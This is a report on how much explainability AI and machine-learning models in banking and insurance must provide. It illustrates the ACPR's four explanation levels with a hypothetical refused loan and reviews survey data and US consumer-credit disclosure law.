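# How Much Explainability AI Systems Need in Financial Decisions

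## What it means to explain an AI financial decision

Explainability in finance is the extent to which a bank, insurer or lender can explain an automated system's output to a particular person. It comes up when a system refuses a loan, sets an insurance premium, flags a payment as suspicious or helps determine the capital a bank must hold against losses. Lenders have used statistical models for such work for decades. Machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past data, made decisions harder to explain, because the models that predict best are often the hardest to understand. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), cites an industry survey in which explainability was the top issue that financial firms raised with their supervisors about AI.

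### A refused loan

A hypothetical lender uses a model to predict each applicant's risk of default, meaning the chance that the borrower will fail to repay, and refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 15%. One applicant, Ana, has a high ratio of debt to income (D), two missed payments on her record (M) and a short credit history (H). The model uses only these three factors and treats each as either present or absent, so eight predictions, one for each combination, describe it completely.

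| Factors present | Predicted risk of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 4% | Accept |
| D | 8% | Accept |
| M | 10% | Accept |
| H | 5% | Accept |
| D + M | 22% | Refuse |
| D + H | 10% | Accept |
| M + H | 12% | Accept |
| D + M + H (Ana) | 26% | Refuse |

Even with the whole model on the page, it takes some thought to explain why the lender refused Ana. None of the three factors is enough for a refusal by itself. An applicant with none of them has a 4% risk. Alone, a high debt ratio adds 4 percentage points, missed payments add 6, and a short credit history adds 1. If these effects simply added up, Ana's risk would be exactly 15%, and the lender would accept her. Her risk in the model is 26%, mostly because a high debt ratio and missed payments together add much more risk than the sum of their separate effects. With a long credit history, her risk would be 22%, and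 the lender would still refuse her. Her risk would be 10% without the missed payments and 12% without the high debt ratio, and the lender would accept her in either case.

Ana probably wants to know whether the lender has her details right, whether it treated her fairly and what she could change before applying again. The loan officer who has to deliver the news is more concerned with how to handle the case. If Ana says the missed payments were her old bank's mistake, the officer needs to know that the decision depended on those payments, and whether to override it or refer it to someone more senior.

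The model validator, an employee who tests models independently of the people who built them, cares less about Ana than about the jump to 22%, which may reflect how indebted borrowers really behave or may be an accident of the data. The board has to approve the model's use, so it needs to know where the model goes wrong and what those errors would cost. The supervisor, the public authority that oversees the lender, wants evidence that the firm understands its model and that the penalty for a short history does not unlawfully discriminate against, say, recent immigrants. Dupont, Fliche and Yang (2020), in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, a discussion document from the French supervisor ACPR, also match the form of the explanation to the reader, with simple explanations for customers, functional ones for the staff who monitor the system, and technical ones for auditors.

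### The terms, and the disagreement over them

Ana asks about one decision, while the validator asks about the model as a whole. A local explanation gives the reasons for one particular output, and a global explanation describes how the model behaves across all cases. "Debt and missed payments together pushed the risk above 15%" is a local explanation of Ana's refusal, and the full table is a global explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues associate local explanations mainly with customers, and global ones with developers, validators and regulators.

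Interpretability is the extent to which a person can follow a model's workings without a separate explanation tool. The eight-row table is as interpretable as a model can be. When a model is too complicated to follow, a firm can use a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces by analysing the model after the fact. Two common kinds are Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs, and counterfactuals, which describe what would have had to differ for the outcome to change. A post hoc explanation can be wrong about the model, a risk that doesn't arise when the reader can follow the model itself.

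Transparency is access to information about a system, such as its data, code, purpose and use, but it doesn't guarantee understanding. The lender could send Ana all its code and she still might not understand the decision about her loan. Dupont and colleagues use the term narrowly, for access to the source code and the resulting models. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses it more broadly, for whatever information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who deal with it.

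Official bodies disagree more seriously about the other two words, "explainability" and "interpretability". In the BIS paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, explainability is about why a model produced an output, and interpretability is about how it did so. NIST roughly reverses this, assigning "how" to explainability and "why" to interpretability. Its explainability concerns the mechanisms underlying a system, which is close to the BIS paper's interpretability, but its interpretability also includes what the output means to the user, given the system's purpose. NIST is revising the framework, so its wording may change. The French document reports a third usage, in which explainability suggests a technical, objective understanding suitable for an audit and interpretability suggests a plainer account suitable for consumers, but it uses "explainability" for both.

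The definitions of explainability that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues collect from financial and international bodies differ, so a lender told to make its model "explainable" would have to ask which definition was meant. For US regulatory agencies, explainability concerns how an AI system gets from its inputs to its outputs, and a technical diagram might satisfy that. The same diagram would not satisfy the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, which wants the people affected to get easy-to-understand information. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, looks for an understanding of the model's workings in non-technical terms.

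From here on, this report uses "explainability" and "interpretability" as the BIS paper does, with explainability always relative to the recipient of the explanation. In this usage, an interpretable model is also explainable, but the reverse need not hold. Both properties are matters of degree, and a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to settle for "yes, to a certain extent", as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write.

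### How three kinds of model reach an output

A scorecard is the oldest and simplest of the models in common use. It gives each characteristic of the applicant a number of points, adds the points up and compares the total with a cut-off. Statisticians set the points by fitting them to the records of past loans. If the points were simply percentage points of risk, a scorecard built from the single-factor rows of Ana's table would compute 4 + 4 + 6 + 1 = 15. Lenders more often work with the odds of default, the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment, and each factor then multiplies the odds:

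odds for Ana = (4/96) × 2.09 × 2.67 × 1.26 ≈ 0.29, a risk of about 23%

Each multiplier is a ratio of odds from the same rows of the table. For example, the odds at 8% are 2.09 times the odds at 4%. This scorecard would also refuse Ana, though its estimate is still below the 26% in the table. A clerk can check the sum by hand in either version, and missed payments have the same weight for every applicant.

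Boosted trees drop that last restriction. A decision tree is a set of branching rules that might check whether the debt ratio is high and, if it is, whether there are missed payments. Each path ends in a number. Because the rule on missed payments can sit on one branch only, a tree can count them heavily for indebted applicants and lightly for everyone else, which is the pattern in Ana's table. A single small tree is easy to read, but boosting builds a series of them, often hundreds. The first tree makes a rough prediction, each later tree corrects some of the remaining errors, and the final output is the sum of all the trees' outputs.

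Anyone with a boosted model's file can trace Ana's application through every tree and add up the results, but the trace has no short summary. A table of every combination of three yes-or-no factors has eight rows, while a table for thirty factors would have more than a billion. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work on cognitive load which suggests that people can understand only about seven rules or nodes at a time.

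The lender might give a large language model (LLM) the text of Ana's application, her bank statements and its lending policy, and instruct the model to recommend a decision. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. The model passes these through many layers of calculation and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software randomly draws one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. This process produces both the word "refuse" and the paragraph of reasons after it.

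An LLM is harder to follow than a boosted model because it is far larger, its parts are unlabelled, and its output depends on a random draw. A boosted tree branches on a named variable such as "debt ratio", whereas an LLM has billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts (OpenAI's GPT-3, an early example, had 175 billion), and its owner cannot simply look up the one that stands for Ana's debts. The random draw means the same application can produce different outputs on different runs. A lender can reduce this variation by having the software always take the most likely token, but the model is still just as large. Developers also often disclose little about the training data. Even when they publish the parameters, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note, it remains hard to assess how the model will behave.

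### How widely firms use AI, and how well they understand it

The best regular evidence comes from the UK, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, survey the industry every couple of years. Their third survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, November 2024), covered 118 firms, 75% of which used AI. Boosted models made up 32% of reported uses, compared with 10% for transformers, the design behind today's LLMs. 46% of firms said they only partially understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely.

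A fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, 105 of them in full, and that 86% used AI. The regulators caution against direct comparison with earlier years because the respondents and scope changed. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code and includes LLMs, accounts for 56% of the systems that firms reported.

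That doesn't mean LLMs decide most loans. Operations and IT is the largest area of use, with about 31% of systems, and firms rate only around 7% of their systems as highly material, meaning important to the business. AI agents can carry out tasks as well as give advice, but no more than 9% of survey respondents expected to use them within a year for sensitive activities such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. Ana's refusal would still more plausibly come from a scorecard or a boosted model than from an LLM.

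In *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, Wraight (2026) reports that 77% of respondents to the same survey claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they had built themselves, while 24% claimed it of systems from outside suppliers. For supplied systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts. Outside suppliers provided 53% of highly material systems, up from 35% in 2024. Firms are therefore increasingly buying the systems that matter most to them, although they report knowing less about the systems they buy than about those they build.

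These figures are all self-assessments, and nobody tested the 77%. They also don't show a trend, because the 2024 figures cover all of a firm's AI together, while the 2026 figures separate the systems it built from those it bought. In the 2024 survey, 81% of firms that used AI had some method for explaining it, most often a ranking of which inputs matter, but only about a third of firms claimed complete understanding, so even by firms' own account, having an explanation method evidently doesn't guarantee fully understanding the model.

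Explanation methods are less common outside the UK. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 352 financial firms and 130 regulators between October 2025 and January 2026. Of the firms, 81% were adopting AI at some level, and 54% were at least piloting it for credit risk modelling, the kind of work that produced Ana's 26%. While 79% of the regulators rated explainability as critical or important to their objectives, half of the firms had adopted methods for it, and only 37% were concerned about opacity as an operational risk. Participation was voluntary and the sample had a relatively large number of small firms, which may partly explain why the share using explanation methods is so much lower than in the UK. The gap between regulators' priorities and firms' practices is wide enough that I doubt sampling explains all of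 it.

The validator needs more than a two-line letter, but the validator's file would be useless to Ana, so giving everyone the fullest possible explanation would be a mistake. The explanation needed also depends on how much harm a wrong or unexplained decision can do, who would bear it, and how easily the firm can reverse the decision. The French supervisor's document therefore proposes a scale with four levels of depth, while other authorities have set different thresholds. This leaves open how much explanation is enough for each audience and whether the answer should be fixed.

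## Setting the level by recipient and stakes

A firm can decide how much explanation to give in five steps. It names the decision, lists everyone who needs an explanation, rates the stakes for each, sets a level of explanation to match the stakes, and records its reasons. Dupont and colleagues recommend much the same procedure in the French supervisor's discussion document, and add that everyone involved in governing the algorithm should agree on the result.

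Naming the decision can be difficult because a model's output is often only part of it. One banking group described to the supervisor, the ACPR, a process in which a credit application first goes through fixed rules on matters such as age and existing debt. A boosted model then scores the application, with less weight than the rules, and an employee can override the result in either direction. If such a lender refused Ana under a debt rule, describing how the model scored her would not explain the refusal.

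The stakes of the same decision vary with who receives the explanation. Ana could lose one loan, but a flaw in the model that a validator misses affects every later applicant.

The record matters most where the firm has chosen a low level of explanation. Dupont and colleagues want auditors to check early on that this level suits the algorithm's risks, which is difficult if nobody wrote down the reasoning.

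### The ACPR's four levels

The scale in the June 2020 document runs from a general description of the algorithm to a full technical check.

| Level | Question it answers | How a firm reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observation | What is the algorithm for, and broadly how does it work? | Watch how outputs vary with inputs, or write an information sheet on the algorithm, the model and the data |
| 2. Justification | Why does it produce this result? | Simplify material from levels 3 and 4, perhaps with counterfactuals, or train the model to give reasons along with its predictions |
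| 3. Approximation | How does it work? | Apply explanation methods to the model, and analyse the structure of the algorithm, the model and the data |
| 4. Replication | How can the firm prove that it works correctly? | Review the code line by line, and examine all the datasets, the model and its parameters |

At level 1, Ana would learn that the lender estimates each applicant's default risk from three factors and refuses anyone above 15%. At level 2, she would learn that her debts and missed payments together took her over the limit, and that she would have qualified with only one of the two. A level-3 explanation would describe how the three factors combine across all applicants, including the jump in risk when high debt and missed payments occur together. At level 4, a validator would review the code and loan records, rebuild the model and check that it reproduces all eight predictions.

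Dupont and colleagues define level 4 as reproducing the model's behaviour exactly, which doesn't require understanding the model completely. They accept that nobody may be able to understand the inner workings of a deep neural network in full detail. Some of the firms they met had written the same algorithm in as many as three programming languages, a technique that engineers use for critical software. A firm could do that even with a network whose reasoning no one can follow. External software is often the harder obstacle, because even a simple regression relies on several outside code libraries, and a reviewer can't read the code of those that are closed-source.

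The level describes the explanation, not the model. A lender with a small decision tree could show every branch, which would be level 4, or say only that it uses a decision tree with certain inputs, which would be level 1. So a lender can't claim to have explained a decision well just because its model is simple.

Dupont and colleagues blur this point when they later write of an algorithm's own "maximum explainability level". The two uses are compatible as long as the firm distinguishes what a recipient needs, which depends on the recipient and the stakes, from what the firm can supply, which depends on the model and on access to its code and data. If the need is greater than the firm can supply, the sensible response is to change the model or the supplier, since lowering the requirement would leave the recipient just as badly informed.

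The level also measures only depth. For quality, Dupont and colleagues list seven properties of an ideal explanation:

- accurate about the case or the model
- comprehensive, covering all the reasons
- comprehensible to its recipient without excessive effort
- concise enough for the time available
- actionable, so that someone can, for example, override the decision
- robust when the data are noisy or changing
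- reusable, meaning that the firm can adapt it to different recipients

They don't expect any explanation to have all seven, and suggest using the list to compare methods. A single sentence telling Ana about her debts and missed payments is concise and easy to understand, but it isn't comprehensive, because it leaves out the 4 percentage points that her short credit history added.

### The ACPR's table of use cases

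Dupont and colleagues suggested levels for four uses of AI that financial firms had already deployed, and asked the industry to comment on them.

| Use | Recipient | Risk named by the ACPR | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing an insurance claims payment | Customer | Customer satisfaction | 1 |
| | Internal control | Operational, financial, failure to honour the contract | 2 |
| | Auditor | Operational, financial, failure to honour the contract | 3 |
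| Prefilling an insurance quote | Customer | Misinformation, failure of the duty to inform, discrimination | 2 |
| | Internal control or internal audit | Misinformation, failure of the duty to inform, discrimination | 3 |
| Calculating solvency margins | Validation team | Errors in the solvency model, non-compliance | 4 |
| | Board and senior management | Errors in the solvency model, non-compliance | 2 |
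| Raising asset-freezing alerts | Compliance analyst | None, if the algorithm leaves the analyst's method unchanged | 1 |
| | Internal control | Missed matches, false alarms, non-compliance | 2 |
| | Auditor | Missed matches, false alarms, non-compliance | 3 |

For claims, the level of explanation rises as the recipient's job moves from the single payment to the algorithm. Control staff watch the process every day and need to know why it produces the payments it does. Auditors evaluate the algorithm, so they need to know how it works. Level 1 for customers is harder to defend, because the table lists "customer satisfaction", which is a risk to the insurer, but not what the customer might lose. A general description of the algorithm won't much help someone decide whether to dispute an offer of half the cost of a new roof. Level 1 seems enough only if the insurer pays the claim in full.

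The quote system came from an insurer that wanted to sell home insurance to existing customers, such as those with car insurance. Its model predicted whether the customer lived in a house or a flat, whether they owned or rented it, how many rooms it had, when it was built, and whether to insure valuables. Customers get level 2 because insurers have a legal duty to tell them why they are being offered one product and not another. Internal control and audit get level 3 because they have to check the system for breaches of that duty and for discrimination.

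The insurer disagreed about the customers, thinking they needed a clear request to check the form more than an explanation of the guesses. That is fair for the guesses, since customers know how many rooms they have, and an error they fail to correct can become a false declaration. But checking the form doesn't tell customers why the policy suits them, and people don't always check. The system originally ticked the valuables option on every quote, and 60% of customers unticked it. It is unclear how many of the other 40% wanted the cover and how many missed the box. The insurer later let the model's prediction decide whether to tick it.

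Solvency margins are the capital a firm holds to absorb losses and still pay what it owes. An error in calculating them could put the whole firm at risk, which is presumably why the validation team gets the only level 4 in the table. The board approves the model but doesn't audit its code, so it needs a simplified explanation of the results. For now, the level-4 row probably applies to few machine-learning models. Pérignon, of the business school HEC Paris, says AI is indispensable in the models that grant loans but still very rare in those that calculate regulatory capital.

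Asset freezing has the largest gap between how important the task is and how much explanation the person doing it needs. Banks must block payments that involve people on sanctions lists. At the bank in the ACPR's workshop, rule-based software flagged possible matches, and a neural network then sent the more sensitive alerts straight to a senior compliance team. An analyst on that team can compare an alert with the list without knowing why the alert arrived. Control staff and auditors need more explanation because they have to judge whether the network does as well as people did. The law also judges the bank by the result, so a missed match has serious consequences.

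A second banking group used machine learning to look for suspicious transactions, which can't be checked against a list. Its compliance experts did use explanations to support their decisions to drop or confirm an alert. Their job is similar to that of the first group's analysts, but they have to judge whether a pattern of behaviour is suspicious, and the explanations are relevant to that judgement.

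### A refused loan, a blocked card and a chatbot

The ACPR's table doesn't include a loan refusal. Nearly all respondents to the public consultation wanted worked illustrations of the levels, and they suggested examples including a refused loan (Dupont, 2020, *Gouvernance des algorithmes d’intelligence artificielle dans le secteur financier*, the ACPR's analysis of the responses). The levels below are this report's own application of the scale to Ana's refusal.

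| Recipient | What is at stake | Level | What the explanation should cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Losing the loan, perhaps because of an error in her record | 2 | Why the lender refused her, and what would have changed the result |
| Loan officer | Confirming a wrong refusal or overriding a right one | 2 | The same reasons, and which corrections to her record would reverse the decision |
| Validator | A flaw that affects every applicant | 3, or 4 if the model also feeds capital calculations | How the factors combine, and whether real borrowers behave that way |
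| Board | Approving a model that loses money or discriminates | 2 | Why the model refuses the people it does, and where it goes wrong |
| Auditor or supervisor | Failing to notice an unsound or unlawful model | 3 | How the model works, with evidence on its errors and on different groups |

The case closest to Ana's in the ACPR's table is a customer with an insurance quote, at level 2. Ana has more to lose than that customer. She can't reverse the refusal herself, and she may lose a home because of it. She wouldn't learn from a level-1 explanation whether the missed payments mattered, so she wouldn't know to dispute them. Level 3 would add how the model treats other people, which she doesn't need. The law also sets its own minimum for customers, whatever level the firm chooses.

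The loan officer also gets level 2, but needs different content. Suppose Ana says her record is wrong. The officer should be able to see that she qualifies if the missed payments were a mistake, but not if the mistake was in the length of her credit history. Unlike the sanctions analyst, the officer has no list to check and has to decide how far to trust the model. Dupont and colleagues recommend that staff not write or reword the algorithm's explanations, because the reasons may then no longer match the factors that produced the result. Under that advice, the officer can add context for Ana but shouldn't replace the model's reasons with more tactful ones.

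The level of explanation a validator needs depends on what else the lender does with the model. Dupont reports that respondents to the consultation thought level 4 could be right for scores that feed regulatory capital, but not for every lending score. The choice hardly matters for a model with eight possible outputs, because replicating it would take an afternoon. Replicating hundreds of boosted trees would take far more work, although not necessarily too much for a large bank. At the banking group with the three-stage credit process, validators receive the full source code of each new credit model and rerun it to verify the results, which already covers much of level 4.

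A blocked card payment needs much less explanation, at least at first. Suppose the bank's fraud model stops Ana's card at a supermarket, and she can release the payment by replying to a text message. Level 1 is enough, because she only needs to know that an automatic fraud check stopped the payment and how to confirm that it was hers. Detailed reasons would do little for her and might help a thief, and the scale allows for a level-1 explanation where a firm must not disclose how a model behaves. If the bank instead locked her account for two weeks and she couldn't pay her rent, she would need level 2, even if the model and its output were identical, because she could no longer undo the result quickly and would have to contest the decision.

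Level 1 should also be enough for an internal chatbot that helps staff find passages in the lending policy. Staff need to know what it is for, which documents it searches and what kinds of mistakes it makes, and they can check its answers by opening the policy. Respondents to the ACPR's consultation similarly thought that explanations of language-processing models were often of limited use, and that firms should control these models by their results. But if loan officers started refusing applicants based on the chatbot's summaries, the chatbot would become part of the lending decision, and the lender would need to repeat the five steps.

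### Two other ways to rate a use

Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, ran a series of workshops with the Global Risk Institute for people from industry, government and universities. In the resulting report, OSFI's *Financial Industry Forum on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), all the participants agreed that the right level of explainability depends on several factors, including these four:

- what needs explaining, which could be the weight of each input in one prediction, the whole model, or the part AI played in the final decision
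- who needs the explanation
- how material the use is, with credit decisions and capital measurement needing more than chatbots and marketing
- how complex the model is

Audience and materiality correspond roughly to the ACPR's recipients and risks. Asking what needs explaining is a useful addition, because a level-2 explanation can cover one result or results in general, and the level number doesn't show which.

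Complexity affects how much a firm can explain, whereas the other three factors affect how much explanation people need. If a complex model earned a firm a lower requirement, the firm could avoid explaining its decisions by choosing a model that nobody understands. The forum's report instead concludes that some models may be too complex to be appropriate for certain uses, though many participants were comfortable with opaque models as long as controls kept them within set limits. These are the participants' views, not official guidance. OSFI sets out its own expectations in *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect on 1 May 2027.

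*Navigating the Neural Network* (Hammer, 2024) proposes sorting uses of AI into three levels of risk to help regulators decide where to require explainability.

| Risk | Characteristics | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | Possible discrimination, large effects on markets, large client losses, or responsibility for detecting fraud and money laundering | Financial advice, home loans, insurance underwriting for individuals, hiring |
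| Medium | Sensitive customer information, privacy breaches, possible manipulation of customers | Customer service chatbots, internal document analysis |
| Low | Process automation, documents that aren't sensitive | Marketing materials, data entry, calendars, meeting notes |

Ana's refusal, if the loan was for a home, and the supermarket fraud check would both count as high risk. So would the sanctions alerts for which the ACPR assigns the analyst level 1. The two schemes don't really conflict, because Hammer rates a whole application and the ACPR rates what each person needs from it. A bank that gave the deepest explanation to everyone involved in a high-risk use would burden the sanctions analyst with material that doesn't help to compare a name with a list. Hammer agrees that the explanation should depend on who needs it, but the taxonomy doesn't account for the recipient, so it is better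 suited to identifying which uses deserve attention than to deciding what each person should receive.

Hammer also concedes that the ratings are debatable, and gives marketing as an example. Biased marketing could mean that disadvantaged groups hear less about products that would help them. This harm is easy to underrate because people who never see an offer have no decision to complain about, so a firm that judged its stakes by the number of complaints would miss it.

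### Where the scale is weak

Dupont and colleagues call their scale "by definition an over-simplification" of an explanation's quality. It is meant to help a firm choose a target, and the firm still has to examine the explanation in other respects.

The most important of these is whether the recipient understands the explanation. The second banking group first showed its compliance experts tables of Shapley values, which quickly proved inadequate. The bank then built a graphical display, also based on Shapley values, that was easier to interpret and act on. Because the underlying analysis was the same, both versions would be at almost the same level on the scale, even though only the display was usable.

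The asset-freezing row lists the analyst's risk as "none", which assumes that the algorithm doesn't change how the analyst works. But in the same document, Dupont and colleagues warn that people may systematically follow an algorithm's results, including the wrong ones, because they are more exposed to blame if they contradict it. An alert's arrival on the fast track suggests that the match is probably real, so an analyst might become quicker to block such payments, or less careful with alerts that came by the ordinary route. The bank could test this by sending analysts a random sample of alerts without any sign of how the network had rated them, and comparing the decisions. Until someone does that, "unknown" would be a better entry than "none".

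The consultation drew 26 written responses, from banks, technology suppliers, consultancies, trade associations and research institutes. Most accepted the definitions and agreed that the level should depend on the recipient and the importance of the use. The few who wanted to change particular levels wanted them higher. According to Dupont, they suggested:

- level 2 for insurance customers, who may want to know why a claims payment is so low
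- level 3 for the asset-freezing analyst, to build trust in the model and direct attention to the relevant details, with one respondent preferring level 4
- level 2 or 3 as the default for any explanation to a consumer, a proposal from one respondent

These requests came from a group made up largely of firms and their suppliers, who would have to do the extra work. Dupont's list of respondents includes no consumer groups, which might have asked for more. The respondent who preferred level 4 for the asset-freezing analyst also noted that the row omitted several recipients: the bank's customers, the French financial intelligence unit and the data protection authority.

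Others questioned the scale itself. They found the boundary between levels 2 and 3 blurred, because a justification is often a simplified approximation. Dupont notes in a shorter summary of the responses that some considered level 4 unattainable in practice and closer to quality assurance than to explanation. A few thought the levels seemed to complement one another and doubted that they should be ranked. These criticisms look right, since levels 2 and 3 differ partly in presentation and level 4 is about proof. A firm would therefore do well to write down the question each recipient needs answered and use the level number as shorthand for it.

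Several respondents wanted the level to reflect how stable the explanations are, because some methods give radically different reasons for nearly identical cases. If Ana and a neighbour with almost the same finances received unrelated reasons, both letters could count as level 2, even though at least one would probably be misleading.

*The ACPR's guidelines on explainability* (Télécom Paris, 2020), a critique by Astrid Bertrand, argues that the ACPR underestimates what customers need. Bertrand cites a Dutch court ruling that people have a right to understand how a model affects them, even when humans validate its recommendations. The critique somewhat overstates the problem by treating level 1 as the ACPR's standard for customers in general, since the customer with an insurance quote gets level 2. The criticism does apply to the customer with a disputed claim.

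The ACPR's later statements tend to support the same view. In November 2025, its designated chairman wrote in *Implementing effective surveillance of AI in the financial sector* (Beau, 2025) that customers dealing directly with an algorithm must have a guaranteed right to an explanation of the decision or offer they receive. That is hard to reconcile with level 1 for someone disputing a claims payment, because a general description of an algorithm doesn't explain a decision. Beau still holds that explanations should differ by recipient. Everyday users should understand a system well enough to avoid both blind trust and general mistrust, while controllers and auditors need more advanced technical and functional explanations.

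However, Beau doesn't use the four levels and refers to the 2020 document only as earlier work. At the time, the ACPR was still developing its method for evaluating AI systems. *L'équité algorithmique dans le secteur financier* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), its next discussion paper on AI, deals with fairness. The levels in the table are still suggestions, and a firm that adopts them can't be sure an inspector will agree with its ratings.

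## The minimum owed to the customer

Lenders can decide how far up the ACPR's scale to go, but the law sets a minimum for what lenders must tell customers they refuse. US lenders must give the main reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. EU customers usually have to ask, but can then learn how the system used their data to reach the result. UK customers have similar rights, and UK law now gives firms more freedom to automate the decision.

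### United States: the principal reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending and, since 1976, has also required lenders to give reasons for adverse decisions. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) Regulation B, a lender takes "adverse action" when it refuses an application, closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit. It must then send an adverse action notice that either gives specific reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. The CFPB's *Sample Form C-5* (2022) illustrates the second option, which gives the applicant 60 days to ask for the reasons and the lender 30 days to provide them.

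The lender must tell Ana the principal reasons for its decision. It isn't enough to say that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. In its official commentary on the regulation, the CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, but warns that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender that uses a scoring system must still include every factor that was a principal reason, even if there are more than four.

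The reasons can be very brief, because the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The CFPB's notes to the sample forms let a lender write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. By that standard, Ana's lender could probably give only "ratio of debt to income" and "missed payments" as its reasons. She could check both facts, but she wouldn't learn that she would have been under the limit with only one of them. The US minimum is therefore a limited version of level 2 on the French scale.

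If the lender used a credit report, the file that a credit bureau keeps on a borrower, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also applies. The lender must name the bureau and tell the applicant that she can dispute errors and, within 60 days, get a free copy of the report. As Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve Compliance Violations in 2022* explains, the lender must also state that the bureau didn't make the decision and can't give the reasons for it. If a credit score played a part, the lender must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. The usual limit is four factors, or five if one is the number of recent enquiries about the borrower.

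Key factors explain the score, but they don't always explain the refusal. Ana's credit bureau knows about her missed payments but not her income, so her debt ratio can't be one of its key factors, even though it was half the reason for the refusal. The CFPB's commentary therefore treats the two duties as separate, and a lender can't meet the ECOA duty by copying out the key factors.

The applicant's rights also depend on where the data came from. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a borrower refused credit after a check of her rental history, whose rights depend on how the lender obtained the record. She may not know how the lender obtained it.

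Customers who are charged more have a weaker right to an explanation than those who are refused. If the lender offers Ana a smaller or more expensive loan and she accepts it, Regulation B does not treat the outcome as adverse action. The FCRA fills part of this gap. A lender that uses a credit report to set materially worse terms than many of its other customers get must send a "risk-based pricing" notice or routinely give applicants their credit scores. Insurers have a stricter duty, because the FCRA treats a higher premium as adverse action if it is based even partly on a consumer report.

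### What the CFPB withdrew and what still applies

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022) concluded that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal, even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. Lenders therefore may not use an algorithm that prevents them from giving such reasons, and failing to understand their own model is no defence. A footnote added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for the least interpretable models.

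The bureau's second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), was about lenders that give vague or inaccurate reasons. Many lenders use a checklist from the sample forms, and the bureau warned them not to tick the nearest box when the real reason isn't on the list. If an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably be unlawful, even if the lender treats profession as a guide to future income. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would have to give a detail such as the type of shop.

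The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, although the 2022 circular's own page has no withdrawal notice. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) covers dozens of documents and gives three general reasons. The bureau now wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on firms, is cutting back enforcement, and doesn't think anyone was entitled to rely on non-binding guidance. It complained that much of its past guidance went beyond the statutes, but didn't cite either circular. It also described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

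The legal duty survives because the circulars didn't create it. Congress required specific reasons in the statute, and the official commentary to Regulation B says they must match the factors "actually considered or scored." Neither has an exception for complicated models. Lenders have lost the circulars' worked examples, and the bureau has said it will limit its enforcement to what statutes require, which reduces the pressure on lenders to comply. State attorneys general, bank supervisors and the Federal Trade Commission can still act, and borrowers can sue under ECOA themselves.

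The bureau then changed Regulation B itself in 2026. According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* page, a rule issued on 22 April made three changes:

- It removed liability for disparate impact, meaning a practice that disadvantages a protected group without any intent to do so.
- It narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants to statements of an intent to discriminate.
- It restricted special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

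Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) gives the effective date as 21 July 2026 and notes that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the statute. A second rule, issued on 1 May, reduced the data that lenders must report about small-business loans, including their reasons for refusals. That data goes to the bureau, so the change doesn't affect what a lender tells the business it refused.

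The bureau lists no changes to the adverse action notice, but the April rule could make the notice less useful. Suppose an applicant learns that her occupation counted against her, and that the model treats jobs held mostly by women as riskier. Before July, she could have argued under Regulation B that the effect was unlawful whatever the lender intended. Now she would have to persuade a court that the statute still allows that claim, or prove intent. Two organisations are challenging the rule in a federal court in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

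### Colorado and California

Colorado's revised AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), it will require banks to tell customers when AI plays a part in decisions that affect them, show them all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes. The requirement to show all the data is broader than the federal one. Ana would see her short credit history listed along with her debts and missed payments, and could correct it if it was wrong.

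But an applicant whose lender used two hundred inputs could read the full list of data without learning which three were the reasons for the denial, so the Colorado disclosure works best alongside the federal notice. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's detailed rules also cover servicing and collection. They could matter to people who already have a loan, for example if a model decides who gets more time to pay.

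Federal law may limit what states can add. In *Fair Credit Reporting Act; Preemption of State Laws* (2025), the CFPB took the view that the FCRA generally overrides state laws on credit reporting. A lender could cite that view to challenge a state duty to disclose or correct credit-report data, but a court would have to decide whether the CFPB was right.

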